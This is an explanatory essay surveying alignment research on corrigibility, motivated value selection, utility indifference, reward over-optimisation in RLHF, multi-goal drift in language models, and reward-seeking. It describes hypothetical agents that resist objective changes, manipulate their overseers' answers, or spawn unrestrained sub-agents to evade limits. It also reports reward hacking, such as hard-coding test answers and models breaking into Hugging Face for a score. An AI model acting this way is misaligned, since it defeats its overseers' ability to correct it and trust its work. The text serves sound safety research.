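An agent that is unsure which objective is right has little reason to protect any one candidate, but it has reason to protect its way of learning. Suppose it gives objective A a probability of 60% and objective B 40%, and expects to earn 10 points once it finds out which is right. If an engineer fixed its belief at A, it would expect only 6 points, so it would resist the engineer even though it would welcome evidence for A. If no evidence could change the probabilities, the agent would protect its mixture of A and B like any other fixed objective.

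Incomplete preferences offer less protection. To an agent that can't rank food against water, 10 units of food are neither better nor worse than 5 units each of food and water. It has no reason to turn itself into an agent that cares only about food, or to spend anything on preventing that change. But it would resist a change that made it waste half its budget, since 5 of each is better than 2.5 of each.

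Mild objectives can have the same weakness. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan it considers good enough. If it accepts any plan with an expected output of at least 9 paperclips, then turning itself into a paperclip maximiser is an acceptable plan. An upper limit of, say, 11 paperclips rules this out, because a maximiser would far exceed it. Homeostatic objectives have such a limit built in. But limiting the number of paperclips doesn't limit how much effort the agent puts into getting exactly the right number.

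### A lazy agent with a tireless copy

A commenter used this gap to criticise the proposal in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. The commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and which finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because a tiny gain in security isn't worth the effort. But it can rent a server, copy its own code and remove the part that makes effort unpleasant. The copy then works without rest to become ever more certain that the bin holds 100 paperclips.

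Suppose that having exactly 100 paperclips is worth 1,000 points to the AI and that a fortress would raise the probability from 99% to almost 100%, a gain of about 10 points. The AI would lose 50 points for the effort of building the fortress itself, so it doesn't build one. Making the copy to build it instead would subtract only 1 point, leaving the AI about 9 points ahead. If the AI disliked the copy's effort as much as its own, it would lose 51 points and reject the plan. The argument therefore depends on the AI disliking only its own effort.

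*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes a more precise version of this dislike. The AI would lose utility each time a bit changes in the system, very little at first and much more as the amount of processing grows. A copy on a rented server would avoid this penalty unless "the system" included everything the AI sets in motion. That is hard to define, because an AI also sets things in motion whenever someone acts on its advice.

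*Can we just make it lazy?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a lazy AI would be willing to build a harder-working one, or to cure its own laziness, if that were easy. A longer page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, predicts that training an AI on problems that penalise excessive effort would produce only a superficial fix, because pushing the world in one direction is a simpler rule than pushing it by the right amount and never building anything that pushes harder. This prediction is a judgement based on past research, not a proof, so it leaves open whether some form of mildness could last.

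Pihlakas agreed with the commenter that an agent might build such a copy, but said homeostasis is only one of several properties a safe agent needs. He also rejected the assumption that building the copy would have no downside. In his view, the main agent should be accountable for whatever its sub-agents do, and a properly built sub-agent would respect all the main agent's targets and recognise that each further wall adds less security. He added that someone who orders 100 paperclips will normally take them away, so the AI need not guard the bin forever.

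This reply describes how an agent should build a sub-agent, but not why the agent would build it that way. The agent would lose by launching the copy if the fortress used steel that the agent needed for another target, but it would lose nothing if the steel belonged to a neighbour whom no target mentioned. Accountability helps only if the agent's objective includes avoiding blame and people can trace the copy back to the agent.

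Giving the agent many targets doesn't solve this either. Multiple targets restrain a single agent partly because it can do only one thing at a time, and the commenter had noted that a sub-agent removes this limit. The AI can eat lunch while its copy builds the fortress. Even a copy that inherited every target could go back to building the fortress once it had met the others.

### When people change the target

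Pihlakas also argues that a homeostatic agent needn't resist new targets, because it is designed on the assumption that targets may change. Whether this works depends on which target the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose its target is 100 paperclips, people plan to raise this to 200, and it loses points equal to the square of the difference between the number of paperclips and its target. If it judges a future with 200 paperclips by its current target, it loses 10,000 points, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

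If the agent judges each future by the target in force at the time, the same future counts as no loss. But the agent then has a reason to seek an easy target, for instance by persuading people to ask for however many paperclips are already in the bin. The post says that an agent should neither resist changes to its targets nor cause them, and leaves the details for later work.

Armstrong (2015) analyses both problems in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. In motivated value selection, an agent's present values lead it to manipulate the process that will determine its later values. It may not have to lie to do this. It could ask the people most likely to give the answer it wants, question people when they are tired, or choose leading examples.

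In his example, an agent gives equal probability to the moral view that only baking cakes is good and the view that only causing deaths is good. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which view is right. It will believe their answer. The table shows its expected score in several versions of the problem.

| Version | If it asks | If it doesn't ask |
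|---|---|---|
| It judges later actions by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It judges later actions by the values it will have then | 2 | 1.5 |
| It uses later values and can predict the answer "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| It uses later values, can predict "cake", and can bake three cakes or cause one death | 3 | 1.5 |
| It can predict "cake" and already values only cake | 1 | 1 |

In the first version, the agent expects asking to lead to either one cake, which scores 0.5 under its present values, or three deaths, which score 1.5. The average is 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5, so it avoids asking. The problem is solved if the agent judges each future by the values it will have in that future, because asking then scores either 1 or 3, an average of 2.

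The agent also goes wrong when it can predict the answer. If it expects to hear "cake", it avoids asking, because the answer would commit it to making a single cake. Without the answer, it can cause three deaths and still count them at half value. When cakes are the easier option, it would instead give up as much as 1.5 points to hear "cake".

Armstrong's remedy is that an agent which knows what its values will be should have those values already. For every objective u and every action a, the agent's current probability that u is right must equal the average probability it expects to have after taking a:

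E[P(u is right) | a] = P(u is right)

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn a lot, because a probability of 50% can move to 0% or 100%, as long as the agent considers both equally likely.

This rule doesn't cover statements that mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without moral advice, it makes three of the easier thing and scores 1.5. If it expects to be told that the harder option is right, asking would lead it to make only one and score 1, so it prefers not to ask. The rule is still satisfied, because the agent's average probability for cake is 50% whether or not it asks.

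Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy". He thought an agent that met this condition and judged its later actions by its later values would have no reason to manipulate its own learning. But he didn't know how to build such an agent and suspected the condition might be too strict to be useful. An uncertain agent without these properties could interfere with attempts to correct it well before it reached fully updated deference.

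### Paying an agent to accept a change

Armstrong could prove more about a design that compensates the agent for each change. When people replace its objective u with a new objective v, its score becomes

v − E[v | change] + E[u | no change]

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Suppose the agent expects 100 points under u if nothing changes, and 30 points under v if the change goes ahead. Its new score is v − 30 + 100, which it expects to equal 100. It gains nothing by blocking the change or by bringing it about. The added constants are the same whatever it does next, so from then on it simply maximises v.

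The proof requires that the agent can't achieve unlimited utility. The signal for the change must also pass through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. This makes "no change" a real possibility that the agent can use in the formula.

The agent gives no weight to its future objectives. If people planned to switch it from making paperclips to making medicine tomorrow, it would still destroy a medicine factory today to make one more paperclip. It also has no reason to maintain the equipment that delivers the signal to switch. Armstrong acknowledges that it could create sub-agents without the updating mechanism, so, like the lazy AI, it could pass its work to something that people can't restrain in the same way.

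### Changing goals to win trust

Miller and colleagues develop Omohundro's third exception, in which an agent changes its objective to improve how others treat it. Suppose an AI would gain 10 points if Alice helped it, and it promises her a reward that would lower its score by 3. Once she has helped, the AI would gain nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. But if she can see that the AI has added a 5-point penalty for breaking promises to its objective, she can trust it. She helps, the AI gives her the reward, and it ends up with 7 points by its original objective instead of 0.

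The AI can't get this result just by planning to keep its word, because Alice is responding to what it will want after she has helped. An AI will therefore normally change its objective in this way only if it expects the change to serve its old objective better, it cares how others treat it, and they can observe at least part of its objective, for example by reading its code.

The benefits of being trusted won't always lead an agent to make itself honest. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, in which case the AI loses 10. If they can't tell which it is, they raid the fields instead, and the AI loses 2. An AI that can't lie would announce that its castle was strong whenever that was true, so its silence would reveal weakness. It would lose 5 on average, while an AI with a reputation for lying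 would lose only 2 because the attackers wouldn't believe its claims.

Alliances could make objectives more mixed. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each adopt an objective that weights the two products equally. Suppose this raises output from 100 to 120 of each. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its objective. If war would leave 40 of each, while submission would bring 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips, both agree to submit. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it judged each change an improvement at the time.

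The agent could have avoided this by accepting the first change only with a rule that any later change must also be an improvement by its original standards. Its allies would worry that it had hidden a program to restore its old objective later. Miller and colleagues expect that an agent that had sincerely changed would search itself for such programs.

These small games and stories show that an agent could have reason to change its objective, but not how often this would happen. They also apply only while other agents are strong enough to matter. Miller and colleagues say that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its original goal, and that is when people would most need it to be restrained.

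### Merging several objectives into one

An agent's internal decision-makers can make similar bargains with each other. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?*, they can agree to drop their vetoes and, if the agent can rewrite itself, make that agreement permanent.

Suppose one member cares only about food and the other only about water. Each day the agent is equally likely to be offered 3 units of food in exchange for 1 of water, or 3 units of water in exchange for 1 of food. Each member vetoes the offer that would leave it with less of what it cares about, so the agent rejects both. If the members commit to accepting both offers, each gains an average of 1 unit a day. On these offers, the agent now behaves as if it were maximising food plus water, which is a single complete ranking.

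That ranking can bring back the extreme outcomes that the vetoes prevented. An agent that maximises f + w will swap its last 5 units of water for 6 of food. If the members already had diminishing returns, the merged ranking would have them too. The members could also limit their commitment to the offers they foresaw, and an agent that follows Petersen's rule would accept both offers without rewriting its preferences.

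The members may disagree about which offers are likely. Andrew Critch studied a related case in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where two people with different goals and beliefs build a machine together. They want a policy that can't be changed to benefit one person without harming the other, judged by each person's own beliefs. Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂]. When the machine observes something, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to the observation, so priority shifts towards whoever predicts better.

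Suppose the weights start equal, and one person thinks that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads while the other thinks it has a 40% chance. The ratio of the first person's weight to the second's becomes 2 to 1 after heads, or 1 to 3 after tails. Each person expects to hold 58% of the weight after the first toss, so both are happy to agree. But if the coin lands heads 16 times in 20 tosses, the first person ends up with about 809 times as much weight as the second.

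A merger that began with equal weights can thus end with one objective almost entirely in control. Members with identical beliefs would keep their original weights. When their beliefs differ, the objective of the member who predicts better comes to dominate, even though being right about a coin doesn't make that member's goals more worth pursuing.

### What a stable design would need

A lasting restraint would have to meet several conditions, and researchers have proved only some of them, each for a particular kind of agent.

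| Condition | Closest result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent neither blocks nor causes approved changes to its objective | Armstrong proved this for his compensated agent | The agent sacrifices its future goals for tiny gains today |
| The agent preserves the means of correcting it | Nayebi proved this for an off switch in a single round | Over many rounds, the proof requires an agent that cares very little about the future |
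| Its copies and successors have the same restraint | Nayebi's theorem for many rounds includes agents that create other agents | The same limit on caring about the future applies, and lazy and homeostatic agents have no such theorem |
| Its objectives stay separate without causing avoidable losses | Petersen proved that a suitable rule avoids sure losses and limits how many comparisons past choices settle | The proof assumes that the agent keeps following the rule |
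| Its balance survives bargaining with other agents | Miller and colleagues suggest checking each change against every earlier objective | Nobody has proved that this works |
| The objective that lasts is a good one | Armstrong leaves this as the larger part of the problem | The answer depends on the evidence and on how the agent learns from it |

Armstrong points out that giving his compensated agent an active wish to learn new values, one of the properties it lacks, would destroy the balance that makes it indifferent, although designers could calculate how large the effect would be.

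## Does uncertainty about rewards reduce over-optimisation in practice?

Experiments with language models and simulated robots show that uncertainty about rewards can reduce over-optimisation, sometimes almost to nothing. It works when the measured uncertainty is high for the answers or actions whose estimated reward is too high. If all the reward estimates share the same error, the measured uncertainty is low and the system still learns to exploit the error.

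### How developers train and test reward models

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how much people would like a language model's answers. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the network to give that answer a higher score. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

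P(answer 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model to write answers that score highly. In best-of-n sampling, they leave the model unchanged, generate n answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. In both cases, the reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and over-optimisation begins when raising the score further no longer improves the answers.

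People would have to judge an enormous number of answers to find that point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

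The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

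If the proxy's errors had been ordinary random noise, the gold score would never have fallen, so regressional Goodhart can't explain the whole pattern. Either the errors had heavier tails, or optimisation found unusual answers that the proxy misjudged, as in extremal Goodhart.

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it works when a language model is optimised against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), reward models that reasoned before judging did better on fixed tests than models that judged immediately, but usually led to worse results when used to train a language model. Over-optimisation also occurs when a language model is trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

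### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) was an early proposal from robotics for using reward uncertainty. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the paper proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants and interpret it in light of those situations.

In a gridworld called Lavaland, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works on a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to cross maps that are 5% lava, which she never considered.

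The reward is a weighted sum of a route's features, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. The robot assumes that the designer probably chose written weights w̃ that lead to good behaviour on the training map, as judged by her intended weights w:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, under w, of what a robot following w̃ would do on the training map. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Because the training map has no lava, every possible weight for lava explains her choice equally well. The robot therefore learns about grass and dirt but stays uncertain about lava.

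This uncertainty alone would not keep the robot off the lava. Suppose it considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised its expected reward would drive straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the robot plan for the worst of a sample of possible weights, here −10. Taking the worst weight separately at each step proved more reliable than taking it once for the whole route. Worst-case rules depend on how scores are scaled, so the planner also needed a common reference point for the candidate weights' scores. The average features of the training route worked best.

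The robot avoided the lava more often than one that took the written reward literally. When lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, it coped by choosing a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements for each square and nothing that detected lava. It still did well if the designer fitted her reward directly to those measurements. It did worse if a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

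The main drawback is that the robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot should ask the designer about such cases. Their method also requires realisability, meaning that at least one of the reward functions the robot considers must match what the designer wants. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, there might be no weighted sum of those values that did so.

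### Three ways to combine reward models

For language models, researchers often estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble of several reward models and comparing their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine these scores into one reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

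Suppose three reward models judge three answers to the same question. Answer A is clear and correct. Answer B is a strange text that exploits a flaw in model 1. Answer C is a padded list, and all three models overrate padded lists. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Real quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.7 |
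| B | 2 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7.0 | 3 | −5.3 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8.0 | 7 | 7.7 |

If A and B are the only options, the mean selects B because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The other two rules select A. When C is also available, all three rules select it. The models' scores for C are as close together as their scores for A, so the penalty is equally small for both.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of a single formula:

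r̃ = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

r̃ approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed, subtracting a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) from the mean gives exactly r̃. Otherwise the penalty can be too large, as it is for answer B, whose penalised score of −5.3 is far below the lowest score any model gave it. With β = 1, the full formula gives 5.7 for A, 3.8 for B and 7.7 for C, so C still scores highest.

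The penalty is also imprecise in small ensembles. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. They add that any such formula is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate it uses.

### Two tests with different conclusions

Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five smaller models. The models in each ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set their starting weights and the order of the examples. In some experiments, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the examples, because human raters often disagree on about that share.

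With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it without lowering performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

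In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are consistent with a source text. For the first two tasks, they trained the reward models on human preferences. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models on general text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and PaLM 2, a general language model.

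Human choices between two responses provide information only about the difference between their scores, so a reward model could add 100 to every score without changing any prediction. An ensemble that uses the lowest score from its models would then never use that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model so that its scores for the two responses in a pair sum to roughly zero.

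The 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they differed when used to select answers. Two models with separate pretraining chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining worked best. On the Reddit task, the answers they selected beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models. The scoring rule made little difference, and the simple mean was usually the best or close to it.

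Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific ways trained language models had exploited the rewards. About 50% of assistant answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and included longer passages copied from the posts. The models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores didn't help.

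They suggest that this happens because ensembles measure uncertainty well only near the kind of answers they were trained on. An ensemble's members disagree about borderline cases, but optimisation pushes answers far beyond these, where all the members may extend the same pattern in the same direction. In the human data, for example, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but after training, the language model's summaries were much longer than either.

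The kind of error in the training data probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues added errors at random, so the errors didn't consistently favour any feature of an answer. Human preferences, however, can be biased in the same direction across thousands of examples, and every reward model trained on them can learn that bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

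### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Several recent methods try to detect answers unlike those the reward model can score reliably. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. The prediction error is low for familiar kinds of text and high for unusual ones. During best-of-n sampling, they subtract a multiple of this error from each answer's score.

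The tests used questions with known correct answers, so the results don't depend on a gold model. A language model with 3 billion parameters answered school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The small network trained only on answers to school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model, best result at any n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
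|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, generating more answers eventually made the results worse, and far worse on BigBench-Hard. The penalty prevented most of this decline on school maths. On the other two tests, however, the best method was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer. Most of the improvement there came from distrusting the reward model everywhere, which is cruder than detecting where it is unreliable. The penalty also lowers the scores of excellent answers that are unusual, much as the Lavaland robot avoids the pot of gold, and it does not catch mistakes that are common among typical answers.

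*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty about rewards during reinforcement learning. A common training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is from the group's average. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good short answer scores 8, but a long one full of buzzwords scores 20 and pulls the average up to 9. The short answer is then 0.15 standard deviations below average and the long one 1.66 above, so training discourages the better answer.

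In one study, the reward model predicts a range for each score, and answers with a wide range have less influence on training. The researchers adjust the width of the ranges on held-out examples so that the true reward falls inside them a chosen proportion of the time. They report less reward hacking on three preference datasets. The guarantee on the ranges assumes that new answers resemble the held-out examples, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers, so the ranges may become unreliable as optimisation gets stronger.

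Other researchers build caution into the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that learns to give low scores to answers from a language model selected for exploiting it. This can correct errors that an ensemble's members would share, if training produces examples of them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal features lie far from those of answers the model gave before reinforcement learning.

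### How far gridworld results carry

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports the most striking figure, up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but in much simpler settings. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points and loses 0.1 for each step. It can also visit trap squares, which give 4 points but are harmful according to the real objective.

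The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value and receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It scores an action as

J = μ/(1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where μ is the average estimate, σₘ is the disagreement among the estimates and σₕ is the disagreement among the annotators. Singha sets λ to 2 and both α and β to 0.5. An action worth 4 with both disagreements equal to 1 then scores only 1.3.

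On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, this agent visited traps 274 times in its last 100 attempts, while a standard learning agent visited them about 4,290 times. Three other methods that limit risky learning did no better than the standard agent.

The result depends heavily on how the experiment represents uncertainty. Singha assumes that reward errors can be large only where measured uncertainty is high, and the simulated annotators are built to fit this assumption. One annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement between annotators marks the traps. Real people might all like a deceptive answer. The agent still reduced its trap visits from about 16 to 4 when it used only the disagreement among its own estimates, while the full method reduced them to almost none.

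It is also unclear how well the agent performed its actual task. On the smallest grid, its average return under the real objective was −4.0, exactly the return for wandering all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap. But its return under the flawed reward was 9.1, the return for reaching the goal in about ten steps. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, although the stated definition gives 13.1.

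In a simulated walking task, standard agents reached returns of about 350, while Singha's stayed near 110. A reference robot penalised for jerky movements averaged 108. Singha interprets the standard agents' higher returns as exploitation of the simulator's physics, but low returns can also come from an agent that has learned less.

These experiments support only the conclusion that discounting rewards prevents exploitation when uncertainty is concentrated on the bad rewards. They provide little evidence about whether uncertainty will be concentrated there for a language model. An agent on a small grid visits the same squares repeatedly, so its estimates can settle, whereas a language model can keep producing kinds of answers that nobody has rated.

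### Errors that uncertainty cannot reveal

Comparing reward models with one another can't reveal an error they all share. In the earlier example, the three models gave the padded list an average of 8 when it was really worth 3. Their scores could have been the same if the list had really been worth 8. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general. Adding an amount to an answer's real quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged, so no calculation based only on the scores can distinguish the two cases.

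They also describe how much a larger ensemble helps. Suppose J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging 100 reward models with independent errors reduces the variance of the error a hundredfold. If the errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance only by a factor of 1.7, and no number of models can reduce it by more than a factor of 2. The models' expected disagreement is proportional to 1 − ρ, so the ensemble appears more certain when its models' errors are more correlated.

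*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for training. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the language model trained on it approaches the one the true reward would produce. If the reward models share a bias, the language model approaches the best model for the biased reward.

Training experiments have produced both collapse despite many judges and perfect agreement on wrong answers, as this theory predicts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgements of several evaluators. Its accuracy on school maths problems improved at first, then fell while the evaluators' reward kept rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that earned rewards when its answers to a question agreed. It learned to answer 0 to science questions regardless of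 their content. In one case, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Every attempt agreed, so a penalty for disagreement would have been zero.

Detecting an error that every model in an ensemble shares requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks an answer exactly. One stronger judge is not enough, because its own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges can solve this problem if their errors are independent, and recommend using two different kinds of judge, such as an exact checker and a separate language model.

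Gold reward models have the same weakness as a single judge. If the gold model and the proxies all favour long answers, an experiment will record longer answers as better. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this in their own results. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more over-optimisation than evaluation with the larger reward model, which was trained on the same human preferences as the models it was used to check.

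## Do models trained on many objectives keep many objectives?

Training a model on many objectives doesn't guarantee that it will learn many goals. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model rewarded for accuracy, politeness and caution might adopt all three as goals. It might instead learn a single goal of producing whatever the program or model grading it will score highly. A complex training objective can therefore leave a model with a goal that is simple to state, and good behaviour during training isn't enough to tell which kind of goal the model has learned.

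### Models that start balanced and drift

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep several goals in balance during a long task. They wrote four simple tasks, all in text:

- In the sustainability task, the model harvests food from a stock that regrows.
- In the single-target task, it keeps one quantity near a setpoint while random changes push the quantity up and down.
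- In the two-target task, it does the same for two independent quantities.
- In the balancing task, it divides a limited harvest between two goods with diminishing returns.

After every step, the model received the current levels and its reward. The rewards correctly penalized overshooting a target. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each attempted every task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

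Both models mostly succeeded with a single target. With two targets, they often did well for a while, then kept increasing one quantity far beyond its target and neglected the other. They failed in similar ways on the balancing task. The table shows four of the failed attempts.

| Task and model | What the model did | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | Stayed near both targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to B | B is 227 above its target |
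| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | Added 10 units of B, then 15, 20 and 25, and eventually 325 at a time | B is 10,978 above its target |
| Balancing, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Moved from a 5–5 split to 6–4, 7–3, 8–2, 9–1 and 10–0, where it stayed | 1,076 of A and 154 of B |
| Balancing with a hint, GPT-4o mini | Moved from 5–5 to 0–10 within six steps and stayed there | 125 of A and 1,105 of B |

Telling the models to balance the two goods helped a lot but didn't prevent every failure, as the last row shows. The 2025 paper gives examples of the failures but no failure rate. It describes failures as frequent when there were two goals, though some attempts stayed balanced to the end. Models that drifted usually didn't recover.

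Both models date from 2024 and were small, cheap models even then. The results therefore say little about how often current models would drift.

### Maximising or imitating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training leaves language models with a tendency to maximise one thing, and that this tendency takes over when the models are confused. They note that one of Anthropic's 2022 training methods combined helpfulness and harmlessness as a weighted sum. To favour balance, they propose applying diminishing returns to each score before adding them together.

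They also offer a rival explanation, which they call self-imitation drift. A language model learns to continue patterns in text, and after 50 steps most of its context is a list of its own moves, so it may continue the list instead of responding to the current levels.

The recorded moves fit this explanation well. The splits 6–4, 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1 form a regular sequence that can go no further than 10–0. The amounts 10, 15, 20 and 25 also form a sequence, and there is no obvious reason for a model maximising B to request only 15 units when it later requests 325. Some failures followed a pattern without maximising anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku used only the numbers 0 and 7 for several steps in one attempt at the two-target task, and GPT-4o mini cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 in an attempt at the sustainability task.

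Imitation doesn't explain why a balanced pattern breaks down. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that long repetition may also shift a model's internal activity, somewhat like boredom or fatigue in people. Researchers could separate the explanations by hiding the model's earlier moves while still showing it the current levels. If the drift stopped, the model had probably been copying itself. The failures would then be weak evidence of what it had learned to value, though they would still matter to anyone who left such a model in charge of a long task.

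### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Training might also give a model a single goal that stays hidden because it produces good behaviour. One possible example is reward-seeking, in which a trained model aims at whatever its grader scores highly instead of at the task. Alexander Meinke, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. The table gives his examples from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026).

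| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Doesn't reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a flaw | A model decides that hard-coding the answers to software tests will score best, and does it | A boat in a racing game circles forever to collect points, with no idea that a grader exists |
| Behaves as intended | A model considers hard-coding the answers but expects a grader to catch it, so it solves the problem | A model simply solves the problem |

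The two models in the bottom row produce the same work until the grading changes. If the reward-seeker decides that nobody is checking, or that the check is easy to fool, it has less reason to solve the problem properly. Meinke thinks current models tend to converge on reward-seeking. He cites an incident in which models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get a high score, and argues that their training can't have rewarded the break-in directly.

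A reward-seeker can have a simple goal and still behave in a complicated way. If its reward has 100 terms, it has to satisfy them all to score well, so it will appear to care about each one. But it cares about them only because the grader scores them. Adding a 101st term would change its behaviour under supervision without changing its goal.

### Why variety may favour one strategy

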